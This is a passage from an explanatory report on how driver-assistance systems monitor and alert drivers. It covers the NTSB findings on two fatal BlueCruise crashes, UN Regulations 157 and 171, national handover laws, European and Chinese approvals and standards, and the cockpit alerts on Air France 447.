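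In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes, and in each the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility, and NHTSA planned to examine how well the new version works and which cars can use it.

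Drivers cannot tell how well a car's cameras are working in sun glare unless the car alerts them, even though they can see the glare themselves. This weakens the argument a carmaker might make that glare is an obvious danger.

NHTSA was separately investigating reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. An alert about camera visibility would not necessarily help in those cases, because a system can detect a red light and still drive through it.

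### San Antonio: how a glance reset the timer

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The Honda's driver died. The NTSB describes the crash in full in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

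BlueCruise's driver monitoring system used a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, the system showed a visual reminder and also sounded a chime, unless the driver was looking at the instrument panel. If the driver still did not look back at the road, the alerts became more urgent and the car eventually slowed to about 6 mph or stopped.

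The flaw was in how the system counted the five seconds. Any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer to zero. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the drive not watching the road without ever getting a reminder. (The system required a longer look after some alerts, such as when the driver had been looking at the floor, but Ford said this was rare.)

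The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The camera system recorded where he looked in the five seconds before the crash.

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver spent one second in five looking at the road, and the car travelled about 175 feet during his longest look at the screen. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum NHTSA recommends for in-car displays. The danger came from the pattern of repeated short looks, which the timer could not detect because it kept restarting.

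The driver had also received reminders 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each meant he had looked away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. The NTSB added the four seconds he spent looking at the screen at the end and calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Each reminder was the first audible alert in its sequence. The driver ended the sequence each time by looking up, so the second lapse brought no stronger response than the first. The strikeout system in McGee's car at least counted earlier warnings, though he could easily clear the count.

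Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a way to measure such a pattern. It looks for a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. None of this driver's last three looks at the road would have been long enough. It also expects a warning after three seconds of looking away continuously, rather than five. These are criteria for a good safety rating, so a 2022 Ford did not have to meet them to be sold in the United States.

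Another reminder might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford driver had just received two and gone back to the screen after both. A third might have come at the right moment, or he might have looked up briefly and then down again. The NTSB has strong evidence that the monitor missed dangerous inattention, but that evidence cannot show what this driver would have done with a better monitor.

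The driver had time to react. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another motorist had changed lanes to avoid the Honda moments earlier.

### Philadelphia: the phone in front of the windscreen

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had apparently broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both men died. The Ford was doing 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

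The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, had been drinking. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis. BlueCruise's camera was not designed to detect impairment.

The driver received one reminder, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded that she was looking at the road and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph the system took two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding the edge of a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thought the object was probably a phone.

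The camera sat on the steering column, pointing up at the driver's face. Its view included her eyes but not the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software inferred what she was looking at from the direction of her gaze, so it could not distinguish the road from something held in front of it.

Investigators tested this in November 2024 at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. They put a driver of similar height in a stationary 2022 Mach-E and adjusted the seat and steering column until the camera's view matched the crash photograph. The driver then looked at a series of markers, with and without a phone in his hands, while Ford's equipment displayed the system's estimate of where he was looking.

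When he looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, the system recorded "Front Windshield", the only zone it counted as attentive. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments. It was generally right about markers just below the windscreen too. The camera could therefore follow his eyes quite accurately, and the mistake arose because the system treated everything in the direction of the windscreen as the road.

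The test used one driver, three inches taller than the woman in the crash, so his position may not have matched hers exactly. The NTSB concluded from the test only that she could have used a phone without triggering a reminder. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and police could not download the phone's data to see whether she was using an app.

She also had less time to react than the San Antonio driver. The curve limited the clear view ahead to about 524 feet, which takes five seconds to cover at 71 mph and almost eight at 45 mph. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before and may have hidden them from her for part of that time. BlueCruise recorded only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead, too little to show whether that car blocked her view. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver could have reacted therefore depends partly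 on that driver obeying the speed limit.

### Why the cars did not brake

Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles, but hands-free mode worked up to 80 mph. Between those speeds, the driver's only backups were forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

Ford told investigators that it chose this limit because of false alarms. At long range, radar can mistake a bridge or a road sign for a stopped car. Ford considered its approach consistent with the rest of the industry. It also said it would not expect current radar-and-camera emergency braking systems to identify a stationary car at night at high speed with enough confidence to brake.

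This is the same engineering argument Tesla made in *Benavides*, and the Philadelphia data support it to some extent. The Ford detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact and gave the detection a confidence score of zero out of five, when emergency braking required a five. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the NTSB could not tell whether the driver received it.

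The argument does much less to excuse what Ford told drivers. The owner's manual said that cruise control was not a crash warning or avoidance system, but it did not say that above 65 mph the system would ignore stationary vehicles, the limitation that mattered most in these crashes. It also said that emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, while warning that darkness could reduce its performance. The manual in McGee's Tesla warned more specifically that above 50 mph cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle.

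### Drivers as the cause, design among the findings

The NTSB named each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. In the San Antonio crash, it attributed that failure to distraction caused by overreliance on BlueCruise. In the Philadelphia crash, it cited the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with distraction and overreliance.

The National Transportation Safety Board listed the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and the way Ford had integrated its speed controls, which allowed her to drive that fast. Ford offered cruise control that followed speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to exceed the limit by 20 mph.

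The NTSB listed the monitoring system's flaws among the report's 20 findings but not in either statement of probable cause, so someone who reads only the probable causes will learn a good deal about the drivers and almost nothing about how the system judged their attention. It found that the timer reset "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction" and that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without an alert. The NTSB may have left these flaws out of the probable causes because it was unwilling to say that a better monitor would have prevented either crash, which the evidence would not have supported anyway.

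The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, though neither driver had done so. It gave Ford credit for the camera and for limiting hands-free mode to mapped highways. Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which test cars independently, had both rated BlueCruise well compared with its rivals. These crashes are a reason not to treat a camera as proof of adequate monitoring. A court would need to know what the software counts as attention, how long it waits and whether it takes earlier lapses into account.

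No US standard specifies how a Level 2 system must monitor its driver, when it must issue reminders or what it must record. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop monitoring standards with SAE International and then make them compulsory. NHTSA did research but issued no rule, and told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024.

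NHTSA has set a standard for automatic emergency braking that most new cars must meet by September 2029. They must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent the collision. If the rule had applied to the car in the Philadelphia crash and the driver had kept to 45 mph, the car would have had to stop by itself.

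The lack of recording rules limits what regulators know about the whole industry. Companies must report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, but only once they learn of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. Because Tesla's cars send the company data after many crashes, much of the difference probably reflects how the companies learn of crashes rather than how safe their cars are.

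### Recommendations, and the open case against the driver

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away, can distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it, and repeats its alerts quickly enough to limit how long a driver looks away. It also wants Level 2 cars to record their alerts and notify the manufacturer of crashes. It asked NHTSA's parent, the Department of Transportation, for general guidelines on designing these systems.

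The first of two recommendations to Ford was to fix the same flaws in its monitoring system. The second was to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and set stricter limits on speeding. Both apply only to new vehicles, so people who already own a Mach-E may keep the old timer even if Ford accepts them in full. A recall can reach cars already on the road, as Tesla's did.

NHTSA, unlike the NTSB, can pursue a recall. It opened a defect investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024, after the two crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. When the NTSB (2026) announced its findings, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, called for action by manufacturers and federal regulators.

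In September 2024, Pennsylvania authorities charged the Philadelphia driver with offences including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. Prosecutors can rely on the alcohol evidence, so their case does not depend on how well BlueCruise monitored her, which makes it quite different from the case against Vasquez. Her lawyers might still dispute the tests, because Pennsylvania's 0.08 standard generally applies to a sample taken within two hours of driving, and the hospital took its sample about three and a half hours after the crash. Police had no comparable evidence against the driver in the San Antonio crash, and officers who checked him at the scene found no sign of intoxication.

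### What the agencies can compel

NHTSA can demand documents and crash reports from a manufacturer, and fine it for failing to comply. If the agency finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, which the company may contest in court. Companies usually file a recall before NHTSA orders one, as Tesla did, which gives them a large say in the remedy. To get a stronger remedy, NHTSA then has to show that the company's is inadequate, which is why an inquiry like RQ24-009 matters.

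The NTSB can investigate and issue subpoenas, but it cannot order a company to change a product. Getting evidence can also be difficult. Investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help and special equipment to read the data from both cars. They also sent Google several subpoena requests for records from the San Antonio driver's second phone number, but had received nothing by the time they finished the report.

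Neither agency decides who must compensate a victim. A recall means a group of cars poses an unreasonable risk, but a claimant must still prove that the defect was a substantial factor in a particular crash. For example, if a driver was watching the road throughout but his Tesla skidded on a wet road, a finding that Autopilot's reminders were too weak would help him little.

The timing of a recall also limits its use in court. Federal rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. A judge may admit evidence of the improvement for another purpose, such as showing that a better design was feasible if the company disputes this. The lack of a recall does not settle the matter in the manufacturer's favour, and neither does compliance with safety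 standards.

The law bars the NTSB's findings and probable causes from evidence in damages suits. Ford could not use the San Antonio report to show that the Ford driver caused the crash, and the Honda driver's family could not use it to show that the timer was badly designed. But courts can admit the investigators' factual records, so a jury could see the log of the Ford driver's glances and hear an engineer explain the 0.2-second reset. The jury might also have to consider why the Honda was stopped in a traffic lane. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit, but the NTSB never established why he had stopped.

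## Rules that set the warning sequence: UN Regulations 157 and 171 and national handover laws

The United States has no standard for how a Level 2 system must monitor its driver. In Europe, the authorities that approve car models apply two United Nations regulations that set when a system must alert its driver. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping, and Regulation 171 covers Level 2 assistance. Countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept each other's approvals under it.

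### Level 3: at least ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that drive a car along a motorway without the driver's help. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The system must deal with every situation it meets, including its own failures. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any operating speed, whereas BlueCruise's cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

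When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, the UN term for a takeover request. If the reason is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For roadworks, bad weather or a fault, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

The system keeps driving during the demand, which starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds, the demand must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel. Entertainment on the car's own screens must stop as soon as the demand begins, but a phone in the driver's hand will keep playing.

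If the driver still doesn't take over, the car brings itself to a stop, known in the regulation as a minimum risk manoeuvre. It normally may not begin this manoeuvre until ten seconds after the demand starts. It should brake at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on, and stop in the safest place it can reach. A car that uses the system above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach that place. After a severe fault the car may begin stopping immediately, so the driver isn't guaranteed ten seconds to take over.

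Before the demand ends, the driver must be holding the wheel and the system must confirm from their gaze or head movement that they are attending to the driving, unless the driver overrides the system by steering or using the pedals. This test is stricter than the one in McGee's Tesla, which required only a hand on the wheel.

Between transition demands, the system must keep checking that the driver could respond to one. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head or body movement, or use of the car's controls. If fewer than two of these signs have confirmed in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the system must immediately give a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, a transition demand follows. A driver reading a newspaper can pass this check, as the regulation intends, but a sleeping driver should fail it. Leaving the seat for more than a second or undoing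 the seat belt also triggers a transition demand.

### Level 2: limits on looking away and letting go

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the groups that draft UN vehicle regulations. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires a Level 2 system to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. At speeds above 10 km/h, each alert must come no later than the times below.

| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
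|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds, or 10 if the eyes are on the road | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 10 seconds later | 3 seconds later |
| Order to take control | No set time | 5 seconds after the stronger request |
| Car begins to stop | 10 seconds after the stronger request | 10 seconds after the stronger request |

A driver who keeps looking away therefore gets a first request within 5 seconds, a second within 8, and an order to take control within 13. The car starts to stop within 18 seconds. An active system must not suppress emergency braking, which Uber's system did in Tempe.

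The 2025 version, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), lets a system stop asking for hands on the wheel on motorways, at up to 130 km/h. In return, it shortens the time for which the driver may look away. The limit stays at 5 seconds up to 60 km/h and then falls in a straight line to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. For a speed *v* in that range:

longest look away = 5 − 1.5 × (*v* − 60) ÷ 70 seconds

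At 120 km/h, roughly the speed of the Ford in the San Antonio crash, this gives 3.7 seconds. That would not have helped much with the driver's repeated short looks at his screen, and Regulation 171 is less precise about that pattern.

Like Ford's system, Regulation 171 allows a look at the road to count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds. But the manufacturer must require a look long enough for the situation and have some way of responding to repeated short glances. The 2025 version adds that if the driver looks back at the road after a reminder and then away again for at least a second within the next two seconds, the system must immediately issue another reminder. It also requires a design that stops drivers from silencing a hands-on request by tapping the wheel.

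The driver's inattention in the Philadelphia crash would be harder to detect, because Regulation 171 judges visual attention by where the eyes or head point. A driver looking at a phone held up in front of the windscreen could still appear to be watching the road. The 2025 version requires a reminder if a hands-free driver's gaze doesn't move for a significant time, which might detect a driver who stares at a phone but not one who glances around. UNECE also accepts that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", so a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else may get no reminder.

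The lockout rules have become much stricter. The 2024 version required a lockout only for the rest of a drive, and only after prolonged inattention had made the car begin an automatic stop more than once. Under the 2025 version, a lockout lasts at least 30 minutes. One automatic stop triggers it, as do two orders to take control or three stronger requests within half an hour. Under that rule, McGee could not have cleared his lockouts by shifting into Park. The car must also ask a locked-out driver to read the information about the system.

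### The same inattentive driver under both regulations

Suppose a driver travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway looks down at a phone and never looks up. A minute later, the car reaches roadworks that a Level 3 system can't handle. The driver is awake and so passes the Level 3 availability check.

| Seconds after looking down | Level 2, hands-free | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver has stopped supervising | The driver may look away |
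| 3.5 | Request to look at the road | No alert |
| 6.5 | Stronger request | No alert |
| 11.5 | Order to take control | No alert |
| 16.5 | The car begins to stop | No alert |
| 60 | Already stopped or stopping | Transition demand |
| 64 | | Stronger demand, with vibration |
| 70 | | The car may begin to stop |
| 79 | | The car comes to rest, at the earliest |

The Level 2 times are the latest that Regulation 171 permits, because the car may be heading for something it can't handle while nobody is watching the road. Without a severe fault, the 70-second mark is the earliest that Regulation 157 permits, because the driver was allowed to look away from the road and needs time to understand what is happening on it.

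The Level 2 car still travels almost 600 metres before it has to start stopping. In San Antonio, the stopped Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. If the driver had looked away as it came into view and ignored every alert, all three alerts would have come before the crash, but the car would not yet have been required to begin its automatic stop. The sequence's safety therefore depends on the driver responding to an alert or on the emergency braking. Under Regulation 157, the system itself would have had to stop for the Honda.

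If the Level 3 driver falls asleep instead, the check may take 30 seconds to detect this, the warning may last another 15, and the demand lasts at least 10. The car can therefore drive for 55 seconds or more with a sleeping driver before it begins to stop.

### Germany: a duty to notice the obvious

Regulation 171 keeps the driver responsible throughout, but Regulation 157 leaves national law to determine who is responsible for the car during a handover.

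Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017. Section 1b, reproduced in the legal publisher Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, allows a person using a highly automated system to turn away from the traffic and the controls. The person still counts as the driver and must stay alert enough to take over at any time. A paper from Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, treats this readiness as a condition for looking away, so a driver who falls asleep has probably broken the law even before the system issues a takeover demand.

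The driver must take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request. The same duty applies when they realise, or obvious circumstances should make them realise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist. A missing alert is therefore not a complete defence. If the system failed to react to a hailstorm, a driver who was answering email could hardly claim not to have heard it, but might be excused for missing some faded lane markings.

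German lawyers usually take *unverzüglich* ("without delay") to mean without culpable delay, which sets no fixed time limit. A driver who spends eight seconds finishing a message after the takeover demand could be at fault, even though Regulation 157 does not yet let the car begin to stop.

The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected to the 2017 bill in comments printed by the Bundestag. It criticised the government for shifting much of the remaining risk onto drivers and called for a fundamental revision. The "obvious circumstances" rule supports this criticism, since it requires drivers who may lawfully look away to notice problems the system has missed. But it would be odd to excuse a driver who noticed the danger and did nothing, just because no alert had sounded. The dispute affects victims less than drivers, because German law generally makes a vehicle's keeper liable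 to victims without proof of fault.

Drivers in Switzerland have a similar duty. According to *FAQ Rechtliches automatisiertes Fahren* (2025), from the Swiss accident prevention council BFU, they may let go of the wheel on motorways but must take over when the system prompts them or the circumstances require it. The council therefore considers it a problem for drivers to pick up and handle objects, so holding a laptop may be wrong even when watching the car's own screen is allowed.

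### The UK: immunity until the handover ends

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the car and in a position to control it but isn't doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. This person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for that instead, as the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains.

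The immunity covers the car's signals and lights, but not the user's own condition or qualifications. Prosecutors could therefore still charge a user who was drunk or had no licence.

According to *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the immunity ends once the car has issued a transition demand and the transition period has expired. After that, the user can be liable for what the car does even if they never touch the controls. An article from another law firm, Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, gives this as a prime example of how a user loses protection.

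The demand has to meet the requirements under which the government authorised the car. If it was too quiet, for instance, the user could argue that their immunity had never ended. The adequacy of the alert could therefore decide whether the user was liable at all in a British prosecution, whereas in *Benavides* it affected only Tesla's share of the blame.

The Act also covers users who take over just before a crash. If the car steers towards a barrier and the user grabs the wheel a second before impact, the user stays immune for an offence that results from what the car did earlier, unless their driving after taking over also contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. In criminal law, this provision guards against the one-sided blame for bad handovers that Elish described in aviation.

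British drivers can't rely on the user-in-charge immunity in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* until ministers bring it into force. The section defining a user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and the official online text marks some provisions as prospective. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already makes insurers compensate victims of accidents caused by a listed car that was driving itself. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* covers listing separately from approval under Regulation 157.

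### What European authorities have approved

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, after more than a year and a half of tests on a track and public roads. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the process drew on 1.6 million kilometres of European driving data and covered more than 400 requirements.

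Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take it again immediately. Sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free. The car gives an inattentive driver a series of alerts, and if the inattention keeps recurring, it temporarily prevents the system from being switched on. RDW says that a driver could not read a newspaper, for example.

RDW lists two other hands-free systems for motorways. BMW's approval covers hands-free driving combined with automated lane changes. Ford's BlueCruise is approved under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exceptions for new technology that the normal rules don't accommodate.

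The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), calls the Tesla approval a provisional one under a procedure for new technologies. Other countries can recognise it while they wait for an EU vote, and Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026) reports that Finland did so in November. The Next Web describes the approval as one under Regulation 171, but that can't be the whole explanation, since approval of a car that simply met the regulation would be valid across the EU without a further vote.

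EU-wide approval normally requires the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 supporters after Italy endorsed Tesla's system in November. Germany's transport minister had backed approval a month earlier, according to Stan (2026) in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. The meeting to discuss approval was postponed, as Reuters reported in *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and is now due on 15 December.

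Tesla has made concessions. In November, RDW approved its request to reduce how far the system can exceed speed limits from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with a 100 km/h limit, that lowers the maximum from 150 to 110 km/h. Tesla has also changed the system's name to "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to the *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about a system's level of automation. European authorities can therefore address a misleading name before approval, whereas California took years to get Tesla to drop "Autopilot".

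RDW says strict monitoring makes Tesla's system safer than other driver assistance systems, but its statement includes no figures for the comparison. NHTSA's investigations can't confirm or refute this claim because, as RDW points out, the American and European versions of the software are not directly comparable. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, says the agency analysed data from cars driven in Europe and is still monitoring the system on the road.

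### China's mandatory standard

China has its own rules for Level 2 systems in the standard GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to a large market, since 70% of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have combined driver assistance, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) describes requirements for basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems. The requirements cover how the system performs and communicates with the driver, what data it records, and how manufacturers instruct and train users. UNECE, by contrast, requires manufacturers to provide information but accepts that it can't guarantee drivers will read or understand it.

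The final draft, as described in Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements*, requires the system to check continuously for hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, and to give graded warnings at set times. It also includes rules for intervening to reduce risk and choosing where to stop, so it follows much the same pattern as Regulation 171.

Chinese officials wanted to correct marketing as well as design. *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* (Li, 2025) reports that an earlier draft stated that Level 2 systems are not autonomous, partly to curb advertising phrases such as "zero takeover". *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry announced the finished standard in July 2026.

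### Whether fixed times can fit every road

A fixed number of seconds is easy to test but can't suit every situation. Ten seconds may be plenty for a driver who was looking out of the window on an empty motorway, but too little for one who was absorbed in a film when the car reached complicated roadworks. Takeover times in experiments also vary widely between people. Under Regulation 171, the fixed time can instead be too long, since five seconds is far too long to look away if the car in front is braking.

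The regulations combine fixed times with more general duties. A Level 3 system must give "sufficient time" for a safe handover as well as the ten seconds, and must keep handling hazards while it waits. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must take drivers' reaction times into account and show the authority that drivers can control whatever the car does. They may also set alerts to come earlier than the limits require. These duties make the rules more flexible, but somebody has to decide what was sufficient, which brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed times avoid.

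A separate dispute concerns how much freedom Level 2 drivers should have. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed another revision of Regulation 171. The revision would let cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, hands-free on motorways and with hands on the wheel elsewhere, including in towns. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls the technology risky.

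China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. Norway's delegate welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the last one. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

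Neither reply answered China's question. If the earlier versions had no known safety problems, that might be because they worked or because nobody had collected the evidence. Regulation 171 should produce some evidence, since it requires manufacturers to monitor their systems and report serious crashes that they learn about. But the drafters have not waited for it, and in May 2026 they were already working on hands-free driving on "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes these as roads with at least two lanes, a barrier between directions, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, and no junctions or crossings at road level.

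### Whether compliance protects the manufacturer

UNECE describes Regulation 171 as setting minimum safety requirements. A manufacturer that followed a timing rule exactly will say that its alerts were adequate. But a court in Florida, for example, could accept that the car met the minimum and still find that a better design was practical and would have prevented the crash.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It gives manufacturers a defence if a defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but maximum times fit that defence poorly, because a manufacturer required to give the first reminder within five seconds can still give it after three, as Euro NCAP recommends. Breaking the rule more clearly harms the manufacturer's case, since a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it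 failed a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

The defence is more plausible for the ten-second minimum in Regulation 157. If someone argued that a Level 3 car should have started stopping after six seconds, the manufacturer could reply that the law required it to wait. But it would have to explain why the system, which was still driving, had not avoided the collision in some other way. The rule would not help a manufacturer whose car was hit from behind because it stopped after six seconds.

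## Cockpit alerts: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulation 157 normally gives the driver of a Level 3 car at least ten seconds to take over. An airliner's autopilot can disconnect without notice, because manufacturers and regulators expect two trained pilots to fly the aircraft immediately and then work out what has failed. The pilots of Air France flight 447 never worked out what had failed in 2009, and the pilots in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 did not do so in time. All three crews faced several alerts at once, and none of the alerts identified the fault that had set off the others.

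On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the crash of flight 447. The pilots, who were supervising the aircraft's automated systems, had died in the crash, and the judges had to decide whether their mistakes excused the companies. In the Tempe case, prosecutors had charged the human supervisor and not the company.

### The last four minutes of flight 447

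The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed two years later. A few hours into the flight, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge at 35,000 feet, near the edge of a storm system. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the external tubes that measure airspeed.

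A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnected with an alarm and a visual signal, and the automatic throttle followed |
| 0:05 | A stall warning sounded for two or three seconds |
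| 0:11 | The co-pilot monitoring the flight said, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:13 to 0:20 | He read out messages from the cockpit screen |
| 0:46 | The stall warning started again and continued for 54 seconds |
| 1:37 | The captain came back, and within seconds the warning stopped |
| About 2:15 | The co-pilot flying lowered the nose, and the warning returned |
| 4:12 | The ground proximity alarm sounded |
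| 4:23 | The aircraft hit the sea |

The original fault, an incorrect speed reading, lasted only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right. But the co-pilot who took control had immediately pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. When it hit the water, its nose was still pointing 16 degrees up and it was falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute.

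### A screen full of consequences

The A330 has an electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM), a screen that lists failures and the actions to take. Pilots learn to get the flight path under control before reading the screen. On flight 447, several of the aircraft's computers detected a problem with the measured speeds, but they generated messages only about how it affected their own functions, such as the loss of the automatic throttle. The crew received no message that the speeds were unreliable, although there was a procedure for that failure.

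One line on the screen may have made matters worse by showing a maximum speed but no minimum. The BEA thought this could lead a crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger and to raise the nose as a precaution. Almost a minute into the second stall warning, the co-pilot who was flying said he had the impression "we have speed", and he then pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

The pilots noticed within 11 seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings. The investigators still saw value in a message saying so, because the crew probably never understood that this one failure explained everything else. They may have taken each new message for a further fault. In the simulator a few months earlier, they had practised a loss of airspeed in which no messages appeared, so the real event looked quite unlike the one they had trained for.

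### A stall warning that stopped when the nose went up

The A330's flight control computers normally prevent a stall. When they detect unreliable speed readings, they switch to a backup mode that lacks this protection, and a recorded voice saying "Stall, stall" becomes the main defence. On Air France 447, this was a proper hazard warning because it named the danger, but neither co-pilot mentioned it.

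The spoken stall warning competed with other signals for the pilots' attention. Another alarm, a continuous chord, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. Nothing on the displays confirmed a stall, because the computers could no longer calculate the speed at which one would occur. A red warning light came on, but it also comes on for many other failures. The flight director, a pair of green bars that show the pilot which way to steer, had reappeared and was at times indicating nose-up.

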